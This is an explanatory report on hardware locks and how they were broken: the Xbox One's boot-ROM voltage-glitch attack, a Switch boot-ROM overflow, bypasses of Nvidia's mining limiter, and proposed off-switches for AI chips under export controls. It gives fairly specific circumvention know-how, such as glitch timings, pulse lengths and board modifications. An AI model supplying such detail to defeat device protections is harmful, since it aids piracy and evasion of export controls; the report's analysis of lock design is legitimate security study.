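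Such people may have succeeded long before 2026. In 3mdeb's account, Chen described a group that bought several consoles, stripped the main chip layer by layer and worked out where to drill to disable its protection. 3mdeb says these methods defeated the security features, but gives few details. If that is right, the group had broken the chip in a laboratory by 2019, more than six years before the first public break. Chen could still say that nobody had enabled piracy, because drilling into a chip is not a practical way for players to get free games.

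### Security inside the main chip

Microsoft designed the main chip with AMD. *Platform Security processor (AMD PSP)*, by Emily, Torus and tuxuser, describes a small security processor that shares this chip with the console's ordinary processor. The security processor starts first, decrypts the next stages of startup code into memory, and only then releases the ordinary processor from reset. Nintendo's lock chip had also controlled the console processor's reset, but through a wire that an owner could cut.

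The security processor begins with a boot ROM of about 64 kilobytes, about 19 of them code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. *Bootloaders*, by the hobbyist group Xbox One Research, describes the next two boot stages as stored in a separate startup file. Microsoft can replace that file in an update, but not the boot ROM.

Each key is available only during the stage that needs it. For example, a key shared by all consoles protects the first replaceable stage, and only the boot ROM can use that key. The keys also change with the software. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of the talk that revealed the break, defeating one version of the system does not let an attacker decrypt future versions. Fuses prevent the owner from returning to an old version, as they did on the Xbox 360.

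Even the operating system can't read the most important keys. Emily and her co-authors infer that the system sends the encrypted header of a game or program file to the security processor, which returns only that file's key. An attacker who controlled the operating system could obtain such a key but not the one that protects it. The main chip decrypts a game as it loads, then encrypts it again with a different key before storing it in main memory, much as the Xbox 360 did with its programs.

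The Xbox One divides its software among virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but share one chip. Xbox One Research's *FAQ* describes three operating systems under a hypervisor. A small host system of about 90 megabytes controls the hardware, a second runs the menus and apps, and a third runs games. A flaw in an app therefore doesn't give an attacker control of a game or the host.

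Microsoft also made it hard to exploit a known flaw on a console with old software. Researchers found a way to attack the web browser but couldn't use it offline, because the browser connected to a network only if it detected Xbox Live, Microsoft's online service, which required the latest update. The system files were also read-only, so restarting the console returned it to a state Microsoft had approved.

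### Measures against glitching

The Xbox One lacked the exposed reset pin, the speed control and the diagnostic signal that had made the Xbox 360's reset glitch possible. Its boot ROM could still produce diagnostic codes, but a fuse turned them off.

The boot ROM also paused at random. According to The CyberSec Guru, it ran about 300,000 instructions, roughly half of which only filled time in 37 pauses of varying length. An attacker who sent a pulse exactly 1.3 milliseconds after the start would therefore hit a different instruction on each try.

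The design was also meant to ensure that a well-timed glitch gained the attacker very little. Early in startup, the security processor set up a memory protection unit, a circuit that limits which parts of memory a piece of code can use. The boot ROM divided its work among 12 protected regions, so an attacker who took over the code that read flash memory could not reach the rest of the processor. At 13 checkpoints, the boot ROM also updated a running hash of the steps completed and stopped if any were missing or out of order.

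Microsoft later added a direct defense, circuits that detect sudden drops in voltage. According to The CyberSec Guru, these were active by the end of 2014, about a year after launch. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a set of Microsoft slides, lists glitch protection as a feature of the Xbox One X, a later model.

### The software attacks of 2024

Two software attacks in the summer of 2024 tested the separation between virtual machines. Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released the first, Collateral Damage, in July. It began with Game Script, an app from Microsoft's store, and took over the kernel of the system that runs apps. It worked on the Xbox One and its successor, the Xbox Series X and S, but unreliably. A failed attempt crashed the console, which then restarted normally.

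Complete control of that system gave owners few new abilities. De Meo explains in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that the attack did not allow piracy and that owners could already control the same environment through an official developer mode. Microsoft fixed the flaw, removed Game Script from its store and blocked the app on consoles, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

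The other attack went further by letting owners copy games out of the console. It used a doctored saved game for *Warhammer: Vermintide 2* to run the attacker's code inside the game's virtual machine. That code opened the files of another game on the console and sent their decrypted contents to a PC. Like an encrypted program protected by a dongle, the game had to be readable while it ran.

An update stopped the first version of this attack. The researchers suspected that the console now blocked opening two games in one virtual machine, so they made *Vermintide 2* disconnect its own files. To their surprise, the game kept running, and they could then open another game in its place.

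These attacks contradict The CyberSec Guru's claim that the Xbox One repelled every software exploit for 12 years. But the console's layers of security limited what the attacks achieved. Copying a game's files to a PC does not make another Xbox accept them, and neither attack gave control of the security processor. Microsoft could respond to both with ordinary updates.

### Two glitches in one start

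Markus Gaasedelen presented his attack, which he called Bliss, at the reverse-engineering conference RE//verse in March 2026. According to The CyberSec Guru, he had started in early 2024 with no experience glitching hardware. He chose to lower the supply voltage for an instant, but he first needed to see what the processor was doing, and an account quoted by Schneier on Security says he had to develop new tools for looking inside the console.

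Small changes in the main chip's power draw helped Gaasedelen identify the supply line that probably fed the security processor. He then connected that line to ground for 100 to 200 nanoseconds at a time during hundreds of automatic restarts. One pulse disrupted the check that determined whether diagnostic codes were allowed. The codes then appeared on unmarked contacts on the circuit board, which let him follow the boot ROM's progress.

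Gaasedelen next attacked the step in which the boot ROM copies the header of the next startup stage from flash memory, which the owner can write to freely. While copying, the processor holds some of the data in its registers, the small stores it uses for calculation. It should then restore the registers' earlier contents, including the address of the next instruction to run. His pulse disrupted the restoration, so the processor jumped to an address taken from his data instead.

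The attack was still incomplete because the memory protection unit confined him to the region for reading flash memory. He needed an earlier glitch to stop the unit from turning on. The processor set up the 12 regions in a loop, and a pulse at the right moment made it leave the loop and skip the instruction that activated the protection.

The random pauses made that moment hard to find, and one signal he tried as a timing reference varied by up to a millisecond. The tiny voltage dips when the chip read three of its fuses worked better. The pulse had to come 268 microseconds after those dips, and the timing varied by only 175 nanoseconds.

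The complete attack used both glitches in a single start:

1. A voltage drop interrupted the setup of the memory protection unit, so every part of the security processor's memory became accessible.
2. A second drop corrupted the end of the copy operation, and the processor jumped to Gaasedelen's code in the copied header.
3. His code altered the saved state of the processor's privileged mode, which gave him full control when the processor returned to that mode.

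All this happened before the boot ROM checked the next stage's signature or changed any keys. Gaasedelen could therefore decrypt the later startup stages, alter them and run them. He could use the console's own cryptographic circuits for the decryption, so he did not need to break the encryption.

### How many tries it took

Semiconductor Engineering puts the success rate of each glitch at about 1 percent. If the two glitches are independent, both succeed in about one in 10,000 starts (0.01 × 0.01). At that rate, 300 tries give about a 3 percent chance of at least one success, and a 98 percent chance requires roughly 39,000 tries.

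A machine can make those tries unattended. The CyberSec Guru reports that the attack succeeded within one to 30 minutes on Gaasedelen's equipment and that better settings might cut the wait to seconds. If one try in 10,000 succeeds, an average wait of 30 minutes requires between five and six tries a second.

iGuides' *Xbox One впервые взломали*, a Russian report on the talk, gives a much lower rate of about one success in a million starts. That would require more than 500 tries a second to succeed in 30 minutes on average, which seems too many for a console that has to restart each time. The figure may instead describe the search for the right settings, which took millions of starts. Turning off the memory protection also changed the timing of the second glitch, so Gaasedelen had to search for that again. The search wore out several flash memory chips.

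Most of his wiring was for observation, so someone repeating the attack would need much less. The CyberSec Guru lists three or four wires soldered to the board, a cheap microcontroller and a transistor that connects the supply line to ground. The installer must also remove a few capacitors under the board, because they smooth out the voltage drops the attack depends on.

Gaasedelen demonstrated the attack only on the original 2013 model. KitGuru's *After 12 years, the Xbox One has been hacked* reports that the Xbox One S, One X and Series consoles are not affected. According to The CyberSec Guru, the later chips split startup between two security cores and monitor the voltage. Gaasedelen suggested that an attacker might glitch the circuit that evaluates the voltage monitors, but he had not tried it. It is less clear whether the attack works on original-model consoles that Microsoft built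 after it turned on the voltage monitors.

### Why Microsoft cannot repair it

No update can change the boot ROM, and updating the code that runs after it would not stop the attack. Microsoft could release a new second stage with more checks, but an attacker who controls the boot ROM could decrypt it, remove the checks and run the result. Changing the keys wouldn't help either, because the boot ROM must be able to decrypt every new version, and the attacker could use it to do so. Microsoft can still ban modified consoles from its online services, as it did with the Xbox 360.

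The attack is nevertheless close to a per-unit break. Gaasedelen did the hardest part once, but somebody still has to open each console, remove capacitors, solder wires and wait for a successful start. Chips of the same design also differ slightly, so the best timing for one console may not suit the next. An installer might then have to repeat part of the search, which would raise c in the cost test.

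The break also affects a limited number of consoles. A commenter in *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, on the technology forum Hacker News, doubts that anyone will sell a modchip. The commenter reasons that it would be illegal in the United States and work only on machines from 2013, so there would be few sales to cover the cost of developing it.

Some of what Gaasedelen obtained applies beyond the console he worked on. Anyone who reads the decrypted system software can look for mistakes in it, and a mistake in the hypervisor could lead to an attack that owners install from a file. That would be a class break, though Microsoft could fix it with an update on consoles whose boot ROM remained secure.

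The attack probably also falls below Microsoft's $600 target. The parts are cheap, and an experienced installer might need only a few hours if the settings transfer. But the target concerned people who wanted free games, and by 2026 the Xbox One's successor had been on sale for more than five years. The games Microsoft wanted to protect in 2013 had already earned most of their money. Gaasedelen said he was interested in repair and preservation. For instance, Microsoft had paired each disc drive with its console, and his method could let an owner replace a broken drive.

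### The Nintendo Switch's boot ROM

The Nintendo Switch, released in 2017, also had its root of trust inside the main chip, Nvidia's Tegra X1. In April 2018, Kate Temkin and the hacking group ReSwitched disclosed a flaw in the chip's boot ROM, and fail0verflow published an attack that used the same flaw. Owners could exploit the flaw without glitching or opening the console.

The chip had a recovery mode that let a factory or repair shop load a signed program through the USB port. An owner could enter this mode by holding two buttons and connecting two contacts in the right-hand controller's rail with a bent piece of wire. The connected computer could then send a routine request for the port's status. The answer should have been a few bytes long, but the boot ROM copied as many bytes as the request specified, up to 65,535. The excess overwrote the addresses that determined where the processor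 continued, so the processor jumped to the attacker's program before checking any signature.

A Switch took far less work to unlock than an Xbox One. The owner needed a cable, a piece of wire and a downloaded file, and the attack worked almost every time. It had to be repeated whenever the console started from a complete shutdown, but small plug-in devices soon made this easy. The attack was a class break that affected every Switch sold up to then. Nintendo could fix the flaw only in new consoles, and the fixed ones began to appear within months.

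The flaw was a missing length check, an ordinary programming mistake. According to The CyberSec Guru, Chen had said that a bug in the boot ROM was the one software mistake Microsoft could not recover from. Microsoft therefore kept that code short and examined it very closely. Gaasedelen had to make correct code run incorrectly, which is why his attack involves soldering.

### Whether anyone was trying

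The Xbox One may have lasted twelve years as much because hackers had less reason to attack it as because of its design. Steil and fail0verflow had argued that pirates benefit from the work of hackers who want to run their own programs. The Xbox One's developer mode let those hackers legitimately run emulators and other homemade software. One Hacker News commenter recalls a Microsoft developer describing the mode as an intentional deterrent.

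Developer mode carried little risk for Microsoft. Xbox One Research explains that the console loads a separate set of keys in that mode, so the keys for commercial games are unavailable. However, Microsoft opened the mode to the public only in 2016, so the mode can't explain the console's first two or three years without a break. It also offered nothing to people who wanted to play copied games.

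Another comment on Hacker News argues that pirates and cheaters could go to the PC, where many of the same games were available, and calls the lack of interest Microsoft's best security measure. OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft's "Most Secure Product Ever"* adds that the console did not sell very well, which would have raised F/N in the cost test.

Modest sales alone can't explain why the Xbox One went unbroken for so long. The original Xbox sold far fewer units than the PlayStation 2, yet Huang extracted its key within months. Having few exclusive games would discourage pirates, but hackers would still gain prestige from breaking the Xbox One first, especially after Dave Weston, Microsoft's director of operating-system security, called it perhaps the most secure device available.

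Attackers broke the PlayStation 4 much sooner than the Xbox One, although both consoles went on sale in the same month with chips from the same supplier. But attackers also had more reason to break the PlayStation 4, because it sold better, had more exclusive games and lacked a public developer mode. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of Microsoft's design from the effect of weaker demand for a way to break the Xbox One.

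More recent events suggest that motive matters. Barr (2026), in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles*, reports that players have broken the PlayStation 5's lock and are pirating thousands of games. He says these efforts accelerated after Sony announced it would stop making discs for new games by 2028. However, hackers had been working on PlayStation consoles for years before that, so the announcement may better explain why more of them joined the effort than why it succeeded.

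Two attacks by capable people give more direct evidence for the design, because in each case an additional layer limited what the attack achieved. Kirkpatrick and Brandt took control of an operating system but still could not run pirated games. Gaasedelen made the processor jump to an address he chose, which would have been enough to defeat many devices, but he then had to find another glitch to escape the memory protection.

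The time from the start of a serious effort to the break is therefore more informative than the time from launch to break. Gaasedelen took about two years to break the Xbox One, compared with the 12 months that fail0verflow counted for the PlayStation 3. He was new to glitching, which probably slowed him down, but he also used AI extensively to write emulators of the boot ROM and the surrounding hardware, help that an attacker in 2013 would not have had. Earlier attackers may have worked for longer and given up without publishing anything.

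## Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining limiter, 2021 to 2022

In February 2021 Nvidia launched the RTX 3060, a graphics card that was meant to run at half speed when mining Ethereum, then the second most valuable cryptocurrency. Unlike a locked console, the card would run any program. The limiter is the closest precedent for a lock on an AI chip, since many AI chips are also graphics processors, or GPUs.

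Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, describes how Ethereum mining worked. The miner's computer combined a block of transactions with a trial number, then mixed the result 64 times with data from a table of about 4 gigabytes. If the final value was low enough, the miner won; otherwise the computer tried another number. Each attempt was called a hash, and miners measured their cards' speed in millions of hashes per second (MH/s). Because each attempt read from the table repeatedly, speed depended mainly on memory, which is very fast on a graphics card.

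Miners were buying cards that gamers wanted. On February 18, 2021, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the RTX 3060's driver would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut the mining rate by about 50 percent. The post also introduced CMP, a separate line of cards for miners. Nvidia had another commercial reason to keep the two groups apart, because miners' used cards had flooded the market when mining collapsed in 2018.

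### A driver with Nvidia's own signature

The driver detected mining, so a miner could try to remove the limiter by editing the driver, as crackers had edited programs that checked for a dongle. Nvidia therefore made the card check the driver's digital signature. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* quotes Nvidia's Brian Del Rizzo as saying that "a secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

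The RTX 3060 went on sale on February 25. Reports soon spread that Chinese miners had cracked the limiter, but The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* found these reports false. None of the miners and pool operators The Block interviewed had seen a working bypass.

In March 2021, Nvidia itself gave developers and Windows testers a driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limiter. bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) reports tests by the German site HardwareLuxx in which one RTX 3060's mining speed rose from 21.7 MH/s to over 41 MH/s when only the driver was changed. Nvidia said the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but other websites already had copies.

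The card's signature check worked correctly, because the driver did come from Nvidia. A signature shows who approved the software and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the maker approved the right version. Xbox owners had exploited the same gap to start Linux through Microsoft's signed programs.

Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, points out that the driver released without the limiter had no expiry date, so miners could use it indefinitely. Every earlier driver that supported the RTX 3060 had contained the limiter, so miners would have gained nothing by going back to an old version. An expiry date would have limited the damage, as would restricting the development driver to listed test cards.

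The driver removed only part of the limiter. It still checked how the card was connected to the computer, and if there were several cards, only the main one ran at full speed. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* explains that to get more cards past these checks, a miner had to attach a dummy display connector to each one and plug it directly into a motherboard, without the extension cables that big mining rigs used. The driver was also for Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux.

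### The revised cards

Nvidia changed the firmware on cards it had not yet made. Smith (2021) reports in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* that revised RTX 3060s began shipping in mid-May. Limited versions of the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti followed later that month, labelled "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR). The new firmware on those three models would not work with any driver older than version 466.71. The leaked driver was version 470.05, so this minimum alone would not have blocked it. Nvidia disclosed few details, but the firmware must have done more than compare version numbers if it was to keep that driver out.

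Like Nintendo's change to the NES circuit board, this remedy did not affect units already sold. Nvidia could not recall the earlier RTX 3060s, and their owners could keep the leaked driver.

### A workload that miners could reshape

The revised firmware blocked the leaked driver, but the limiter still had to detect mining from a program's behavior. This was fairly easy for Ethereum because, as Smith explains, mining it consisted almost entirely of reading memory at random locations, unlike games and most other computing. He had not seen the limiter slow any other workload on the RTX 3060.

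Recognizing a mining program is much harder when its author is trying to avoid detection. In August 2021 the mining program NBMiner began running LHR cards at about 70 percent of their full speed. According to NebuTech's release notes for *NBMiner v39.0*, users chose a target percentage, with 68 as the default. A higher target earned more but was more likely to trigger what NebuTech called the "lock state", in which the mining rate dropped.

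The limiter's detection threshold was sharp. UNIKO's Hardware's *NBMiner 新版可解鎖 NVIDIA RTX 30 LHR 系列顯卡 ETH 算力約 70%* describes a test by the hardware site HKEPC on an RTX 3080 Ti. The card mined at about 55 MH/s with the previous version of NBMiner and at 72 MH/s with the new version set to 69. At a setting of 70, Nvidia's driver detected the mining and slowed the card. Miners could find the threshold by trial and error, because they lost only a little mining time with each failed attempt. The article also reports that the method failed with one Nvidia driver, version 471.11, but worked with others, so miners could avoid that version.

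Nvidia could have made the limiter stricter, but it would then have been more likely to slow games that read memory in a similar way to mining software, and gamers were the customers Nvidia most wanted to please. Miners also benefited from defeating the limiter only partly, because a card running at 70 percent of full speed earns 70 percent of the coins, while a program with its copy protection only partly removed may not run at all.

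Miners also got around the limiter by mining two currencies at once. It slowed only Ethereum mining, so they could use the card's remaining capacity for the second currency. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) says miners got a card's full performance this way.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, ruled out a full unlock, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining*. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released its own. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that the Polish site Benchmark.pl confirmed it worked on an RTX 3080 Ti, which reached 117 MH/s, compared with 85 to 88 MH/s using earlier partial methods. A few owners of other cards saw no improvement. Nvidia had by then put a third version of the limiter on two newer models. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash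 Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported on May 19 that NiceHash had recovered 90 percent of those models' speed.

NBMiner and mining two currencies both left Nvidia's signed driver in place and gave it work that it failed to recognize or could only partly limit. Neither required a forged signature or a stolen key. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* reports that NiceHash did not reveal how its full unlock worked. The unlock may have disguised the workload more thoroughly or used a flaw in the driver.

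### Nvidia stops applying the limit

Ethereum stopped using mining on September 15, 2022. About a month later, owners noticed that a new Nvidia driver for Windows, version 522.25, no longer slowed mining on their cards. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022), dated October 13, says Nvidia had not mentioned the change in the release notes. Shilov (2022), in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, reports that a Linux driver, 520.56.06, also removed the limit, and attributes the news to a Reddit user.

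PC Gamer ran its own test of the Windows driver on Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency that uses nearly the same calculation as Ethereum and that the limiter had also slowed. The mining rate rose from 75 MH/s to over 103 MH/s. The change in the Windows driver is well supported, though the evidence comes from outside tests rather than an announcement. A driver update was enough to lift the limit on these cards, which shows that the limit had been in software.

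The table lists the main measurements. They come from different testers and cards, so only the two rates in each row are comparable.

| Date | What changed | Card | Before (MH/s) | After (MH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Nvidia driver 470.05 | RTX 3060 | 21.7 | over 41 |
| August 2021 | NBMiner 39.0 | RTX 3080 Ti | 55 | 72 |
| May 2022 | NiceHash full unlock | RTX 3080 Ti | 85–88 | 117 |
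| October 2022 | Nvidia driver 522.25 | RTX 3080 Ti | 75 | over 103 |

### What the limiter cost miners

Smith put the profit from an unlimited RTX 3060 at around $5 a day in March 2021. Halving the mining rate cut that profit by at least half, because the card still used electricity. A miner with 1,000 limited cards therefore lost at least $2,500 a day in profit, or more than $900,000 a year if mining stayed as profitable. In the cost test, V was large, N was very large, and c was close to zero because each miner only had to download a program. Someone was therefore likely to find a way round the limiter.

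NiceHash claimed that the limiter "did not discourage miners at all", according to PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs*. NiceHash made its money from mining, and the dates of the published workarounds suggest that the limiter did reduce miners' output. An LHR card bought in late May 2021 and always used with the best published method for mining Ethereum alone would have run at 50 percent of full speed for nearly three months, at about 70 percent for almost nine, and at full speed only for the last four months before Ethereum ended mining. Over the whole period, it would have done about three-quarters as much work as an unlimited card. Mining a second currency would have recovered some of the loss.

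A 25 percent loss is modest for a lock that Nvidia had called secure. The lock may still have affected some purchases, because a miner deciding whether to buy a card in June 2021 could not know that a full unlock would arrive in time to be useful. Nobody appears to have measured how many cards reached gamers because of the lock.

### The mining card with slow arithmetic

Nvidia's cards for miners had the opposite restriction. The CMP 170HX of 2021, which sold for $4,000 to $5,000, kept the fast memory used for mining but was very slow at 32-bit and 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, which is used for fractions. Xing found whole-number and 16-bit arithmetic largely unrestricted, though PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, could not reach the full 16-bit speed. The card used the same chip design as the A100, one of Nvidia's main AI processors, but had 70 of the A100's 108 processing blocks and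 only 8 gigabytes of memory.

Xing tested a workaround that a blogger called niconiconi had published in 2023. Nvidia had slowed the instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third in a single step. The workaround is a single compiler setting that makes the card do the multiplication and addition separately. It raised the card's speed in standard 32-bit arithmetic from 0.39 to about 6.2 trillion operations per second. That is half the chip's theoretical speed, as expected when each calculation takes two steps instead of one.

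The limiter on gaming cards had to infer what a program was for, while the one on the CMP 170HX slowed certain instructions in every program. Programmers still got past part of it by using other instructions, but Xing found no way to restore 64-bit arithmetic, which stayed at about a sixty-fourth of its theoretical speed or less. When the card ran a small language model with the workaround, it processed prompts at no more than 45 percent of the speed Xing expected from the A100's results, probably because the program could not use the chip's special circuits for AI. Changing compiler settings also could not increase the card's memory.

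Nvidia may have returned to workload recognition with the RTX 5090D, a gaming card for China. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* reports that the card has the full hardware of the ordinary RTX 5090 but 29 percent less AI performance. A single user of a Chinese forum said the card, then unreleased, locked itself after three seconds if it detected certain AI or mining work. Nvidia had physically reduced the number of working cores in the previous model for China, the RTX 4090D, but owners could compensate by raising the card's power limit.

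### Intel On Demand

Intel tried a lock on its Xeon server processors that was simpler because it did not have to recognize what a customer was doing. The fourth and fifth generations of these chips contained extra circuits for tasks such as compression, encryption and moving data. Some models shipped with these circuits switched off, and customers could buy a license to turn them on. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* says customers could pay once for permanent use or pay by usage. The lock applied only to these features, and the rest of the processor worked without a license.

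Intel called the program On Demand. Customers objected to paying again for circuits they had already bought, and Tom's Hardware considers it unclear whether the program ever became popular. In November 2025, Intel archived the program's public code and removed most of the documents from its website. Killian notes in *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* that the newer Xeon 6 processors don't have it. Intel had earlier dropped a similar scheme that let buyers of one cheap Pentium processor purchase a code to unlock more of the chip.

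Killian apparently knew of no public way to bypass On Demand, since he hoped that somebody would find a "jailbreak" before Intel stopped supporting the licenses. This is very weak evidence that the lock was strong, because On Demand, like the early SIM cards, may never have faced a serious attacker. A customer who wanted the extra circuits could buy a license or a fully enabled processor, and a company that bypassed the lock on its servers would have risked a lawsuit to save a fairly small sum. If few customers wanted the features, an attacker would also have had few people to sell a bypass to. Nvidia's limiter, by contrast, cost thousands of miners money every day it worked.

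## Proposals to lock AI chips and the dispute over these precedents, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, proposed an AI chip with a license that expires. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a chip with an expired license would drop to 1 percent of its normal speed. At that speed, a month's work would take more than eight years. Ansari also reports that RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, but Intel customers who did not pay lost only the use of some extra circuits.

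The main purpose of the proposed locks is to enforce export rules. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most capable AI chips to China. O'Gara and colleagues suggest licenses for chips that go to countries where thieves or resellers might divert them, because a diverted chip would lose most of its value when its license ran out. Writers on the subject call any such function in or around a chip a hardware-enabled mechanism, or HEM. Ansari surveys 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and finds that off-switches are plausible but have no working prototype, so the debate over whether they would work is largely about older locks.

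### A license file and a meter

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) worked out a licensing scheme that a firmware update could add to chips already in use. Each license is a small file containing its own serial number, the identity of one chip and the number of clock cycles that chip may run. A regulator signs the license with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the public key used to check the signature.

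1. When it starts, it looks in its memory for a correctly signed license that names it and has a higher serial number than any it has used before.
2. If it finds none, it asks for one and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it records the serial number, so that the same license won't work twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another license.

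Petrie's sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At an assumed two billion cycles a second, it lasts just under six days.

Nvidia's mining limiter had to detect whether a program was mining, and miners found ways to evade it. A cycle meter counts the same way whatever the chip is computing, so disguising the program doesn't change the count. Petrie therefore expects the meter to be simpler to build than the limiter, and estimates three months for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version.

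The record of used licenses is harder to protect. If the chip keeps it in ordinary flash memory, the owner can copy the memory, use the license and then restore the copy, reusing the same license indefinitely. Petrie prefers permanent fuses like the Xbox 360's, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds available for this. If a chip has 100 and burns one per license, each license has to last about 18 days for the chip to stay in service for five years. A regulator who wanted to stop the chip might have to wait that long. Turning the chip off forfeits the rest of its license, so frequent restarts would use up the fuses sooner. The alternative is challenge and response, with a fresh license at each start.

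The license check is part of the firmware, so an attacker would try to run altered firmware that omits it. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that predates these proposals, checks its firmware's signature and rejects old versions. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that attackers commonly use voltage glitching against such checks. The Xbox 360's reset glitch was a similar attack, so that console is the nearest precedent for the security of this design.

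Petrie concedes that physical attacks could defeat a lock made only of firmware, but thinks they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. The Xbox 360 gives some reason to doubt this, because once one expert had found the timing for the glitch, installers with ordinary skills repeated it on many consoles. A faulty release signed by the maker would be worse, because owners who had not yet updated their chips past that version could keep using it, as miners did with Nvidia's leaked driver. Petrie offers the design as a stopgap that could be ready within a year, while a stronger version in hardware would take two to four years.

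### A guard in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and Aarne wrote their more ambitious proposal for ARIA, a British government research agency. They would put a small separate computer, called a guarantee processor, beside the AI chip to check that the chip's owner is following agreed rules, such as a limit on the computation used to train a model. The guarantee processor could then sign a certificate of compliance without revealing the model. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can block it.

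One way to build the guard is to replace the network card that connects the AI chip to others. Data center operators can already fit cards from different makers, so an outside company might supply the guard without redesigning the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could separate an added part from the chip more easily than one built into it.

Nintendo's lock chip is the nearest precedent for the guarantee processor, because both are separate parts that can stop the main processor. Owners disabled Nintendo's chip by cutting one pin. Removing the guarantee processor would also disconnect the AI chip from other AI chips, a connection it needs for large training jobs. Someone could still try to wire in an ordinary network card instead, so the enclosure is meant to block access to the wires.

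A tamper-evident enclosure shows marks of tampering that an inspector can find later. A tamper-responding enclosure detects the intrusion and permanently disables the chip before the attacker can bypass the rules or read the secret keys. Designers can also derive a key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes these irregularities and destroys the key, so the chip could no longer sign certificates or decrypt important data.

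Such enclosures already protect the small processors that banks and others use for cryptography. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products held the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American security standard, and nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM device. This is better evidence of security than most console makers had. But the makers publish little about their defenses, and Petrie and Aarne are unsure how well the products would withstand an attack by a state. An AI chip also gives off far more heat than these processors, so its enclosure has to let the heat out without giving an attacker a way in.

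Replacing existing chips may be the slowest part. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a built-in version of the lock to all the leading designs would take one to four years. They estimate another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation stops being useful for the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Until then, a buyer could look for older chips without the lock.

### Ten thousand locks on one chip

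Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of copies of a lock, called security blocks, inside the AI chip. Each block controls a small circuit that the chip needs, such as one that adds numbers or sends data left or right. Each block also has its own allowance of operations, which is zero when the power comes on.

To get an allowance, the block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip passes to a licensing authority. The authority signs a license for that number. The block checks the signature with a public key fixed in its circuitry, and the small circuit then works until the allowance runs out. The chip stores no secret in this version, so an attacker with a microscope or a power meter has no key to extract.

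A compact circuit for checking such signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors at four per gate. Ten thousand blocks would contain about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

The most expensive dongles worked on the same principle, running part of the program themselves, but they needed a function that was hard to guess. A security block's function can be as simple as choosing left or right, because an attacker who knows exactly what the circuit does still has to rebuild it inside a finished chip. The chip's features are finer than most circuit-editing tools can handle, and the attacker has to repeat the work on every chip, whereas a cracker could copy a patched program for free.

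Having many blocks gives less protection if one action can affect them all. Because the blocks draw on the chip's power supply, a dip in voltage may reach many of them at once. If, hypothetically, each dip had a 1 percent chance of making any given block accept a false license, and a block that accepted one stayed unlocked, half the blocks would be open after 69 dips. After about 920, an average of only one in 10,000 would still be locked. Petrie proposes that the blocks make their checks at random times, which would make each dip less likely to succeed. He also proposes glitch detectors that reset a block's allowance. The detectors matter more because they could keep unlocked blocks from accumulating.

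Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for glitch detectors and for circuits that hide a block's activity from power analysis, defenses that need considerable space in smartcards and payment terminals. The objection to the published block is reasonable, but the blocks could be larger. Even at three times the size, 10,000 of them would use only about 1.5 percent of an H100's transistors. Fitting so many extra circuits into a fast chip without slowing it down or introducing faults may be the greater difficulty.

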